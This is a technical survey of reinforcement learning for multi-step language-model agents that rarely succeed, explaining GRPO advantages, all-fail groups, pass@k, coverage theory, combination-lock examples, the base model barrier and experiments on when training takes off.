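# Reinforcement learning for multi-step agents that seldom succeed: reusing early successes and exploring for new ones

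## Why an agent that seldom succeeds learns little from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a scoring rule gives the result a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Developers use it to train language models as agents, which act in an environment over several steps and see the result of each action before choosing the next. An agent might search the web, operate a computer or repair a program. The reward for such work often comes only at the end, and is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not.

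Reinforcement learning works well for an agent that succeeds some of the time, because the algorithm can compare the attempts that worked with those that did not. An agent that almost never succeeds provides few or no successful attempts to compare, so it can train for days, at great expense, and barely improve.

### One agent and one bug

In older ways of applying reinforcement learning to language models, the model reads one prompt, writes one answer and gets one score. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with agents, which see only part of their environment and can change it with each action.

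*When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to fix a bug in dask, a Python library for large computations. Saving an empty array in the Zarr storage format crashed with a division by zero. The agent starts with an observation, the description of the bug. It takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and the environment returns a new observation, such as the command's output. The agent's rule for choosing its next action, based on the observations and actions so far, is called its policy. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, which gives every possible next action a probability.

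In this attempt the agent reproduced the crash, read the shared helper function that writes the data, and changed the size of Zarr's storage blocks from zero to one. This fixed the reported example, but the helper still tried to write empty blocks when other code called it directly. The environment then ran the project's tests. 471 existing tests passed, as did one of the two tests specific to this bug. The other failed, so the reward was 0, the same as for an agent that did nothing.

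An episode is one complete attempt at a task (many papers call it a "rollout" or "trajectory"). An outcome reward is a score given once, at the end of the episode. A sparse reward is one that is zero in nearly all steps and episodes. Episodes can be long. In the bug-fixing tasks of Hou and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, averaged about 84 turns per episode, and each episode received a single reward of 0 or 1.

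### From a reward to a change in the policy

Most of the algorithms in use belong to the policy-gradient family. The idea is to run some episodes and compare each one's reward with what one would have expected. If an episode did better than that, the algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that the actions in it become more probable, and if it did worse, less probable. In symbols:

∇J = average over episodes of (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

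J is the policy's average reward, and ∇J is the direction to move the parameters to raise it. π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action aₜ after the history hₜ, and ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the change in parameters that makes the action more probable. R is the episode's reward, the baseline b is the reward one would have expected, and the difference R − b is the advantage. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that raw rewards from single episodes give an estimate that is right on average but very noisy. Subtracting a baseline reduces this noise.

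The model learns from an episode only through a single number, the advantage. If the advantage is zero, the episode contributes nothing, regardless of how many turns it lasted.

Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline. PPO, a widely used method, trains a second model to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, does without the second model. The policy attempts the same task several times, and these episodes form a group. Each one's advantage is then

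advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote during the episode receives that same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. For long agent tasks, where each episode costs far more, Hou and colleagues used groups of 8.

### One success in eight, and none in eight

Suppose one episode in a group of eight succeeds. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33, about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.125 / 0.33, about −0.38, so the eight advantages sum to zero.

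For pass/fail rewards there is a shortcut, which Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, set out: a success gets the square root of (failures / successes), and a failure gets minus the square root of (successes / failures). For groups of eight that gives:

| Successes in the group | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
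| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO therefore weights a rare success heavily, which has drawbacks. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when only one episode succeeds, the positive half of the update rests on that episode alone, so its chance features are not averaged out. Wang and colleagues add that an agent that guessed the right answer gets the same advantage, +2.65, as one that worked it out.

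The top row of the table shows an all-fail group, in which every episode fails. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and each difference from the mean is 0. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves these differences at 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of GRPO without the division. In that version, a lone success among eight episodes gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125, but every episode in an all-fail group still gets 0.

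How the episodes failed makes no difference either. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight in which four attempts used up their length allowance without running any code, and a fifth ran out after a single failed call. The other three ran code up to the turn limit and settled on a faulty algorithm. These failures call for different corrections, but all eight advantages were zero. The dask episode also came from an all-fail group, so the model learned nothing from an attempt that passed 472 of 473 tests.

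A group in which every episode succeeds also produces only zeros, though there the agent has less left to learn. If each episode on a task succeeds with probability p (the success rate), a group of G episodes produces only zeros with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) applies this formula to published training data and estimates that 44% of groups of eight produce only zeros.

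### Why training on examples usually comes first

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually pretrain a model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. The model can learn from these examples even if it never succeeds at the task itself, because every token gives it something to imitate.

Hou and colleagues found that most of the improvement in Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, came from imitating a larger model's examples. Qwen3-8B initially solved 8.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. After a brief fine-tuning on the larger model's successful episodes, meant to teach it the format of its tools, it solved 11.2%. From there, reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 15.9%, while further imitation of the larger model raised it to 21.5%. Reinforcement learning after this further imitation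 raised it to 24.4%.

Qwen3.5-9B, a stronger starting model, began at 53.2%, and reinforcement learning alone (58.4%) did as well as imitation (57.9%). Imitation's lead shrank, but reinforcement learning gained about five points with either starting model, so this result is not evidence that it learns faster once an agent is competent. Results from video generation better fit the idea that reward teaches little when success is rare. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained video-generating models to solve puzzles with a pass/fail reward. The reward gave a useful signal on mazes, which the starting model already solved fairly often, but little on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where the model's success rate began near zero.

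A fine-tuned model may still seldom finish a task. It was trained on a limited number of examples, and its small mistakes lead it into situations that those examples did not cover. A long task also needs many good decisions in a row, so success rates tend to fall as tasks get longer.

An average success rate can hide how few tasks give an agent anything to learn from. When Hou and colleagues ran the eight-billion-parameter model once on each of its 3,200 training tasks, it solved 10.7% of them. On a fresh attempt, it solved 99.4% of the tasks it had solved before and at most 0.5% of the rest. At a success rate of 0.5%, about 96% of groups of eight attempts are all-fail. If the model's attempts during training varied no more than those in the test, nearly every group was either all-success or all-fail, and almost no task had a success rate near the 10.7% average. The model still learned something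 from reward, as reinforcement learning alone raised its success rate to 10.9% on the failed tasks that another model could solve and to 6.4% on those that neither model could.

### Finding a success, crediting it and keeping it

When an agent's success rate stays flat during training, at least three different things may have gone wrong.

Exploration means trying actions whose results are not yet known, to find better ones. An all-fail group is a failure of exploration because the successful behaviour may exist, but the agent did not produce it. The agent's chance of producing it depends on the starting model's coverage, which is the probability the model gives to successful behaviour. Training can lower that probability. In the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a familiar action usually earned the reward, but a rarer one was right in certain situations. When the rarer action's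 probability was low enough, training kept reinforcing the familiar action and cut that probability by a quarter to a half.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps of an episode caused its outcome. It arises even when successes are plentiful. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that makes one wrong tool call at its third turn and then acts correctly dozens of times. The correct actions receive the same penalty as the wrong one. In the dask episode, reproducing the crash and reading the helper function were sensible steps, and only the edit fell short. If another attempt in the group had succeeded, GRPO would have made all of these steps less likely. Better credit assignment doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails and the outcome reward is the only reward, because the reward to divide among the steps is zero.

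Retention means staying able to solve a problem after solving it once. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tracked each problem in a fixed set through training. In one run on competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 28.2 points, measured from each problem's starting success rate to its best. By the end it had lost 17.5 of those points, and an ordinary progress chart would have shown only the net gain of 10.7. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also reports that many correct solutions appear during training but are missing from the final model. Both papers studied reasoning problems with a single answer, and how much more or less agents forget on long tasks is an open question.

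Forgetting can cause exploration to fail. Shen and colleagues trained a model on number puzzles called cryptarithms and watched it lose solutions it had found. Every attempt in its groups for those puzzles then failed, so it had no correct answers from which to relearn them. The share of training puzzles that gave any signal quickly fell to zero. One response is to store past successes and train on them again, which is known as replay.

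### Counting successes with pass@k

Researchers need a way to tell an agent that cannot do a task from one that can do it occasionally. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent episodes succeeds. For a single task with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three programming problems that the model Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. A hundred attempts raise the chance of solving the hardest at least once from 0.5% to about 39%. Across all 164 problems in the set, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

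The value of p is unknown in practice, and putting an observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. To avoid this bias, Chen and colleagues draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. They then compute the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would all be failures, and subtract it from 1. The estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

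For an agent in training, 1 − pass@8 is exactly the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail. With a large k, pass@k roughly measures coverage. Averaged over many tasks, pass@k can fall while pass@1, the plain success rate, rises, because a model can become more reliable on tasks it already solved some of the time and lose others that it solved once in fifty tries. On any single task, the two must move together. Shen and colleagues found that pass@k fell as pass@1 rose in mathematics and coding.

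### Two meanings of "bootstrapping"

*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical training failures, says that reinforcement learning from outcomes needs a few successes to bootstrap. Bootstrapping here is a loop in which early successes raise the success rate, and the higher rate produces more successes to learn from. At a success rate of 0.5%, about 4 in 100 groups of eight attempts contain a success, and at 5% about 34 do, so improvement is by far the slowest at the start.

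In older reinforcement-learning texts, bootstrapping instead means updating one estimate from another. It requires a value function, a learned prediction of the reward still to come from a given situation. Suppose the value function estimates the agent's chance of fixing a bug at 10%, then at 30% after the agent finds the faulty function. That step can receive a credit of +0.2 before any test has run. This kind of bootstrapping helps with credit assignment, but GRPO cannot use it because it has no value function, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. GRPO relies on the final outcome, and Yang and colleagues find that nearly all methods for language models do the same. Even with a value function, the agent would still need a first success. A value function trained only on failed episodes would predict a reward near zero everywhere, so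 no step would look better than another.

### Kinds of evidence

Some results about rare success come from arithmetic or proof. For example, a group of attempts gives zero learning signal when all of them fail. These results are certain only under their assumptions. One common assumption is that attempts are independent and the success rate stays fixed, which stops being true once training begins to work. Controlled experiments can show cause and effect. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wrote every game their models learned from, so they knew both the model's habits and the right answer, and could change one thing at a time. This control limited the scale of their experiments, and their largest model had 85 million parameters.

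Researchers compare pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, before and after training to find out whether training gave an agent new abilities or made old ones more reliable. The answer depends on how many attempts they can run, since a model that fails a task a hundred times may still solve it on the thousandth attempt. Exploration with delayed reward has been studied longest in games, where researchers can simulate very large numbers of episodes. But many game-playing agents start with no knowledge and choose among a few buttons, whereas a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge and can write anything.

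Training trials with language-model agents come closest to the practical question because they compare several methods starting from the same model. They are expensive, so they tend to be small. Hou and colleagues repeated each method three times, on two models and two kinds of task, which is enough to detect a large difference but not to confirm a small one. Reports on full-length training runs include failures that a paper about a new method might leave out. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which a 14-billion-parameter model trained stably on software bugs for 146 steps but gained no new ability to fix them. Only about 5% of its episodes passed any test. The report attributes the failure to the sparse reward, and also to a pool of only about 280 tasks and the lack of credit for individual steps. How much each contributed is unknown because there was no second run to compare.

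## What calculation and proof say about rare success

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, all of them must go right, and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.9. Its success rate is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, which is about one success in 194 episodes. Only about 4% of groups of eight episodes contain a success. At 0.95 per step, the success rate is about 0.077, or one in 13, and 47% of groups contain a success. Halving the error rate per step therefore makes success about fifteen times as common. Doubling the task's length to 100 steps, at 0.9 per step, reduces the success rate to about one in 37,600 episodes.

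These are averages, and an unlucky agent will need more episodes. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) shows that ln(1/δ)/p episodes are enough to produce at least one success with probability 1 − δ. For the 50-step task with a 0.9 chance of success at each step, about 580 episodes are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success.

### What a group of episodes can teach

GRPO learns from pass/fail rewards only when a group is mixed, with at least one success and one failure. For G independent episodes, the probability of that is

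1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

*PATS* (2026), which proposes a way of giving agents hints during training, shows that the probability of a mixed group, one containing both successes and failures, has a single peak, at a success rate of p = 1/2. For groups of eight, the peak is 99%, and the curve is nearly flat around it. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) calculates that at least half of such groups are mixed when the success rate is between about 0.08 and 0.92. When p is near zero, the probability is close to G × p, where G is the group size, so an agent that succeeds half as often gets about half as many mixed groups to learn from.

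Larger groups don't solve this problem. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* proves that when successes are rarer than failures, getting one mixed group takes at least 1/p episodes on average, whatever the group size, because a mixed group needs a success and successes occur on average once every 1/p episodes. In the 50-step example, a mixed group takes about 198 episodes with groups of eight and about 227 with groups of 64. The larger groups need slightly more episodes because some of their successes fall in a group that already has one.

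Another way to measure the problem is to ask how much information one pass/fail result carries. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses the standard formula for entropy, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result of an attempt gives an average of one bit of information when success and failure are equally likely, and less when the result is easier to predict. At a success probability of p = 0.005, the average is about 0.05 bits. Most of that comes from the rare successes, which give 7.6 bits each, while each failure gives less than 0.01 bits. The table applies these formulas to the 50-step task.

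| Chance of getting each step right | Success rate | Episodes per success | Groups of eight that are mixed | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 | 4% | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 | 47% | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 1.7 | 98% | 0.97 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 1.1 | 33% | 0.28 |

Entropy measures the information in the reward, but a training algorithm may not use all of it. GRPO, for example, discards the small amount in a group of attempts that all fail. It is also easy to conclude too much from such a group. An agent with a success rate of 7.7% fails eight times in a row more than half the time, and eight failures are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any success rate up to about 31%. For this reason, *Follow the Mixed Groups* warns against treating all tasks with a recorded success rate of zero alike.

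### Where the arithmetic fails

The group formula assumes that episodes on a task are independent and have the same success rate. It is very accurate when this assumption holds. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* reports a training run on 6,000 artificial tasks, each consisting only of an adjustable success probability, in which the formula explained 99.9% of the variation in the share of wasted groups. On logs from real training, the formula's predictions were within two percentage points of the actual share.

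Putting an average success rate into the formula is a common mistake that overestimates the share of mixed groups. If every task had the 10.7% average success rate of Hou and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model, about 60% of groups of eight would be mixed. With the success rates from their retest, which lay close to 0 or 1, the figure is about 4%. Because the curve bends downwards everywhere, spreading success rates out around the same average can only reduce the share of mixed groups.

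The 50-step calculation makes a stronger assumption, that the steps are independent, which is seldom true in real work. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the task 90% of the time if one insight decided whether all 50 steps went right, but would never complete it if every episode contained an error. Agents can also repair mistakes. An agent that fixes half of its errors effectively raises its success rate per step from 90% to 95%. In the 50-step calculation, that takes it from one success in 194 episodes to one in 13.

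GRPO can also learn from a group with no full success if partial credit gives its episodes different rewards. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* points out that this can happen in ScienceWorld, a text-based set of science tasks. *PATS* adds that the simple model also fails when environments are random or tasks differ, so the success rate at which learning takes off should be measured in experiments rather than calculated.

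### The combination lock

Theorists use an environment called the combination lock to study cases where waiting for a lucky success is hopeless. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes a version with a chain of H positions and two actions at each. The good action moves the agent one position along the chain, and the bad one rules out any reward for that episode. The only reward is at the end of the chain.

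An agent that acts at random opens the lock with probability 1/2ᴴ per episode. With 50 positions, it needs about 10¹⁵ episodes on average to open the lock once. A policy-gradient method that starts from random actions does no better, because every reward is zero until the lock opens.

If the agent remembers each action that led to the dead end and takes the other action the next time it reaches that position, it makes at most one mistake per position, so it opens the lock within 51 episodes. The reward is as sparse as before, but the agent learns from where its actions lead, which it can observe without any reward.

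R-MAX, an older algorithm, turns this into a general method. It assumes that every action it has not yet tried earns the highest possible reward, so it plans routes to untried actions. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) proves that in an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of T steps, R-MAX needs at most S × A × T samples if an action in a given state always has the same result. When results vary, an agent has to try each action several times. The algorithm UCB-VI therefore counts how often it has taken each action in each state and adds a bonus that shrinks in proportion to 1/√count. Foster and Rakhlin prove that the total reward it loses while learning grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the episode. Researchers later used the same idea in the novelty bonuses they gave to game-playing agents.

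*PC-PG* (2020) tested neural networks on a harder lock. The agent chose between two locks at the start, nine of the ten actions at each position led to a dead end, and each correct action carried a small penalty. In a lock with H positions, random actions reach the large reward with probability 1/10ᴴ, and the penalties push a learner towards the dead ends. PPO opened the lock when it had two positions and failed at every greater length tested. The paper's method keeps a growing collection of policies that together reach as many states as possible, and starts exploring from those states. It opened the locks at every length tested, with every random seed.

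### What the starting model contributes

A language model's choices are not random even before reinforcement learning. The agent with a 0.9 chance of choosing correctly at each of 50 steps needs about 194 episodes on average for one success, while an agent choosing randomly between two actions at each step needs about 10¹⁵. This gap comes from the starting model's coverage, and several recent theorems concern how much coverage an agent needs.

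Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs: the number of responses that the learner draws from the model, and the number whose reward it asks for. They measure coverage by comparing the starting model with the best policy that stays reasonably close to it. The coverage coefficient is the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of

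(probability under the best policy) / (probability under the starting model)

The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the starting model before a good one turns up by chance. When only one response is correct, and the starting model gives it with probability 0.005 while the best policy gives it nearly always, the coefficient is about 200.

Their lower bound uses a problem with one hidden correct response. A learner can draw from the starting model until the response appears, which takes about as many draws as the coverage coefficient. Or it can search the model's possible parameter settings for one that makes the response likely, but the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of features. Unless an algorithm queries the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses, it must do the smaller of these two amounts of work, up to a cap that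 depends on how far the policy may move from the starting model.

However, poor coverage need not raise the number of rewards needed. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that draws many responses but collects a reward only when a pair of responses differs enough from those already scored. It then fits a reward model and uses it to select promising responses from further draws. The number of draws, and therefore the running time, grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, while the number of rewards depends on the number of features and the accuracy wanted. Popular methods such as PPO do not get this benefit, because they rely on drawing good responses by chance.

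Two assumptions limit how far these results apply to agents. The proofs assume a model with fixed features and scores that are linear in them, as if training changed only the last layer. They also assume that drawing a response takes little effort compared with scoring it. This fits a mathematical proof that an expert has to check. But an agent fixing software has to run its commands to find out what happens next, so most of the effort goes into drawing the episode, and reducing the number of final test runs helps little.

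Foster and colleagues also show that exploring piece by piece can replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens, if the best policy is one that a model can write token by token. In the 50-step example, the starting model gives the whole correct sequence a probability of only 0.005 but gives each correct step a probability of 0.9. To explore this way, the learner must be able to return to a half-finished response and try different continuations, which is easy with text but requires saving and restoring the environment when training an agent.

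Coverage has to come from somewhere, and for most models it comes from pretraining. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask how well next-token prediction, the usual pretraining objective, provides it. They define the coverage profile as

Cov_N = probability that (data's probability for a response) / (model's probability for it) ≥ N

where the responses come from the data. It is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so a low value means good coverage. They prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

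Cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of pretraining, can be a poor guide to coverage. It averages the model's errors over everything, and for whole responses it tends to grow with length, which the coverage profile need not do. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that next-token prediction can improve coverage faster than it improves the loss, which helps explain why pretrained models can produce long correct answers. But in an experiment on finding paths through graphs, the model's distance from the data fell steadily during training while its coverage at times got worse. A developer who picks the version with the lowest loss may therefore get a worse starting point for finding rare successes.

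The proof covers best-of-N sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. For training with GRPO, Chen, Huang and colleagues say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. Not every kind of training requires coverage. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) study models trained, with no outside reward, towards the answers to which they assign the highest probability. In that setting, fine-tuning on the best of many samples needs coverage, but they prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can work without it.

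### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove results about policy-gradient training itself. They again assume that the model's features are fixed and training adjusts only the final layer. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, N tokens long, with k possible tokens at each position. They also assume that some setting of the parameters scores each correct token at least γ higher than every alternative when the preceding tokens are correct.

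For a prompt on which the starting model produces the correct response with probability α, a version of policy gradient can raise this to 1 − ε. The number of rewards it needs is, up to logarithmic factors,

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

The factor 1/α is the average number of attempts needed to get one success. At α = 0.005 it is 200, which is manageable. But where the starting model does no better than guessing, α is 1/kᴺ, so the number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the response.

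When training covers many prompts, the difficulty of reaching a low overall error depends on the hardest ones. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe this with the likelihood quantile. For an error of 5%, it is the value of α that separates the worst 5% of prompts from the others. If the starting model has essentially no chance on those prompts, getting the overall error below 5% takes exponentially many rewards in the worst case, a limit called the base model barrier. They prove a matching lower bound for any learner that receives only outcome rewards, so a better update rule does not remove the barrier. Better pretraining does not easily avoid it either, because in their worst case, raising the model's chance of success on the hardest prompts to a useful level takes about as many labelled examples as training it to get them right.

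In the version of process rewards studied, the learner can check after every token whether the response is correct so far. It guesses each token until it gets it right, then moves on to the next. This reduces the worst-case number of rewards from about (kᴺ + 1/ε)/γ² to about (N × k + 1/ε)/γ². With two choices at each of 50 positions, kᴺ is about 10¹⁵ and N × k is 100.

A small experiment matched the theory's predictions. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu pretrained a linear model on 32 clusters of artificial prompts, each needing a response of 128 tokens. For four clusters, the pretrained model's chance of a correct response was below one in 10¹². They then sampled about four million responses during training. With outcome rewards, the success rate on these four clusters stayed at zero while other clusters improved. With process rewards, the average success rate on the four rose.

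They also sampled two Qwen3-8B models, one only pretrained and the other trained further, 64 times on each of 500 mathematics problems. The further-trained model did better overall, but each model failed all 64 attempts on some problems. This is consistent with the barrier but is weak evidence for it, since a model with a 0.5% success rate on a problem would fail all 64 attempts about 73% of the time.

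The results most favorable to process rewards also depend most on their assumptions. A checker that can identify the one correct next token can nearly produce the answer already. But an agent repairing software can reach a working program in many ways, and no test can determine after each command whether the agent is still on course to reach one. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn accurate process rewards efficiently.

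### Reward at the end or at every step

Learning from outcome rewards can take far more episodes than learning from per-step rewards, even when episodes are short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem in which the agent knows in advance how its actions change the environment and has to learn only the reward, which depends on d features. If the agent sees a reward after each step, it can come within ε of the best policy in about d²/ε² episodes. If it sees only the total at the end, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with d, because the total hides the structure that made the separate rewards easy to learn.

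The other main result is more encouraging. It depends on coverability, a property of the environment that measures how widely the agent's possible policies differ in the states they reach and the actions they take there. When coverability is low, an agent that sees only the outcome of each episode can learn in a number of episodes that grows with the cube of the episode length. This is only about one factor of the length more than it would need with a reward at every step.

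The combination lock has low coverability because at any moment the agent is either at one position in the chain or in the dead end. The lock is therefore hard because the agent acts at random, and outcome reward alone would not make it hard. Coverability depends on the environment and the set of policies under consideration, unlike coverage, which depends on the starting model and can improve with training.

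Chen, Jia and colleagues' result does not contradict the base model barrier. When a model writes text, each different beginning counts as a different state, so coverability can be as large as the number of possible texts. Their general algorithm needs few episodes, but nobody could run it on a large language model as it stands, because it has to solve a difficult optimisation problem before each round of exploration. They describe such problems as computationally inefficient.

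### Real tasks are not worst cases

A lower bound of this kind means that some problem meeting the assumptions is hard for every algorithm, not that a typical one is. The combination lock is hard for a random agent because a single mistake makes the episode fail. If a wrong action instead left the agent where it was and the episode continued, random actions would open a lock of 50 positions in about 100 steps. Coding agents are often in this second situation, since a failed command usually uses up a turn and they can try another. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies several properties of environments that let plain random exploration succeed with a provably moderate number of samples, and links them to common test environments where random exploration had worked better than the worst-case theory suggested.

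The steps of real tasks also have much in common. *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper on searching for the shapes of molecules, analyses a series of increasingly long locks in which the correct action at each position stays the same. An agent that goes straight to the longest lock, with T positions, needs about 2ᵀ samples. One that opens the locks in order needs about A × T³, where A is the number of actions, because each new lock adds only one unknown choice. This easy-to-hard ordering, called a curriculum, works here only because the locks share their solutions.

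Software tasks overlap in this way, since nearly all of them involve searching a code base, running its tests and reading error messages. Suppose that 25 of the 50 steps in the opening example are routine steps like these, and that practice on easier tasks raises the agent's reliability on each from 0.9 to 0.99. Its success rate on the hard task then rises from one in 194 to one in 18 before it has ever completed that task, an improvement that a calculation treating each task separately would leave out.

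Guarantees that an agent can learn quickly, such as R-MAX's limit of S × A × T samples, are useful when the agent can visit every state. But a language agent's state is everything it has read and written so far, so the number of states, S, is larger than the number of episodes anyone could run. The agent hardly ever sees the same state twice, so counting visits to exact states gives it no information. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* gives examples where bounds of this type poorly reflect how hard a problem is.

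The theory is weakest for the methods developers use most. Foster and Rakhlin note that existing guarantees for policy-gradient methods hold only if the training data already covers the relevant states, and that little is known about how these methods explore outside small or linear problems. They expect exploration to remain important for agents built on pretrained models, but think it may look quite different from the forms theorists have studied.

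## Controlled experiments on when learning takes off

The number of successes an agent needs before its success rate starts to climb depends on how far each update moves the model, so it can't be calculated from the starting success rate alone, as the average number of episodes before the first success can. Several research groups have studied this on small tasks where they could set the starting success rate or measure it closely.

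### How many successes a run needs

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues set the starting rate by writing every game their models learned from. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit of a room, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. The lock usually works, and the key opens a working lock four times in five. In about one game in 20, the lock is broken and only the hammer opens the chest. A failed try with the key produces the message "nothing" whether or not the lock is broken. The agent earns 1 for leaving the room within a step limit and 0 otherwise.

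An ideal player starts with a 5% probability that the lock is broken and raises it to 21%, 57% and 87% after the key fails once, twice and three times. If the player has one try left and the lock is broken with probability π, the hammer wins with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π). The hammer is better once π passes 44%, so the ideal player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

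The models learned from nine million games played by scripted players. Some switched early enough to win, and others kept using the key until it was too late. The researchers varied the mix of players to set how often a model saw the switch after two failures, from once in 23 such decisions to once in 23,000. They then trained each model with GRPO for 200 steps of 512 attempts each.

This agent gets plenty of reward because the key usually works, but it has few successes with the hammer. A coding agent could have the same problem if it completed routine tasks with a familiar approach and hardly ever tried the one that harder tasks need.

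The test covered nine pairs of obstacle and tool. Of 210 runs, the agent learned to switch tools for all nine pairs in 53, for none in 138 and for some in only 19. In one run, the agent never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. In the runs that took off, the agent had evidently learned a general rule to try the other tool after repeated failure.

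Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict which runs would take off before training them. For each game in a run, they calculated the chance that a group of attempts would contain at least one that switched in time and won. Adding these chances over all the groups in the run gives the expected number of successful groups, D. The curve that best fitted 400 runs was

P(take-off) = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D))

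One run in ten takes off when about 10 successful groups are expected, half take off when 35 are expected, and nine in ten when 80 are. Near the middle of this range, two runs with the same setup can easily end differently, so a single failed run is weak evidence that a method does not work.

The number of successful groups explains why large groups did badly. When the training games showed the switch most often, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256. Every run had 102,400 attempts, which cover only 400 games in groups of 256. About 20 of those games have a broken lock, so a run can have at most about 20 successful groups, however often the agent finds the hammer. A second win in the same group adds little because the first already sets the direction of the update.

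Further tests changed one thing at a time:

| What changed | Runs that took off |
|---|---|
| The same 400 games, played once or eight times (groups of 256) | 1 of 10, then 10 of 10 |
| The same number of groups, with each game played 1, 4, 8, 32 or 64 times | 6, 6, 8, 10 and 10 of 10 |
| Switch shown once in 232 decisions, with the usual budget | 0 of 30 |
| The same rare switch, with four or eight times the budget | 15 of 20 |
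| One budget split into 1, 2, 4 or 8 fresh starts | 9, 7, 5 and 3 of 10 (at least one take-off) |

Playing the 400 games eight times also meant eight times as many attempts, so that comparison alone does not show that repetition helps. The next row does show this, because it holds the number of groups fixed. The count predicted about six take-offs in all five cases, but practice on a game raises the chance of winning it next time. After 100 steps, the chance of a win by switching had grown sixfold on games seen eight times and about 2.5-fold on games the run had not seen.

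The larger budgets are the most informative test. Reinforcement learning seemed unable to discover the rare switch with the usual budget, and training even made the switch rarer. Most runs discovered it when given more attempts, and 15 take-offs occurred, close to the 15.1 that the formula had predicted. Restarting from the original model discarded any progress a run had made towards its threshold. Continuing a run that had failed to take off worked in 21 of 30 cases, compared with 9 of 10 for fresh runs of the same length, but this difference could be due to chance.

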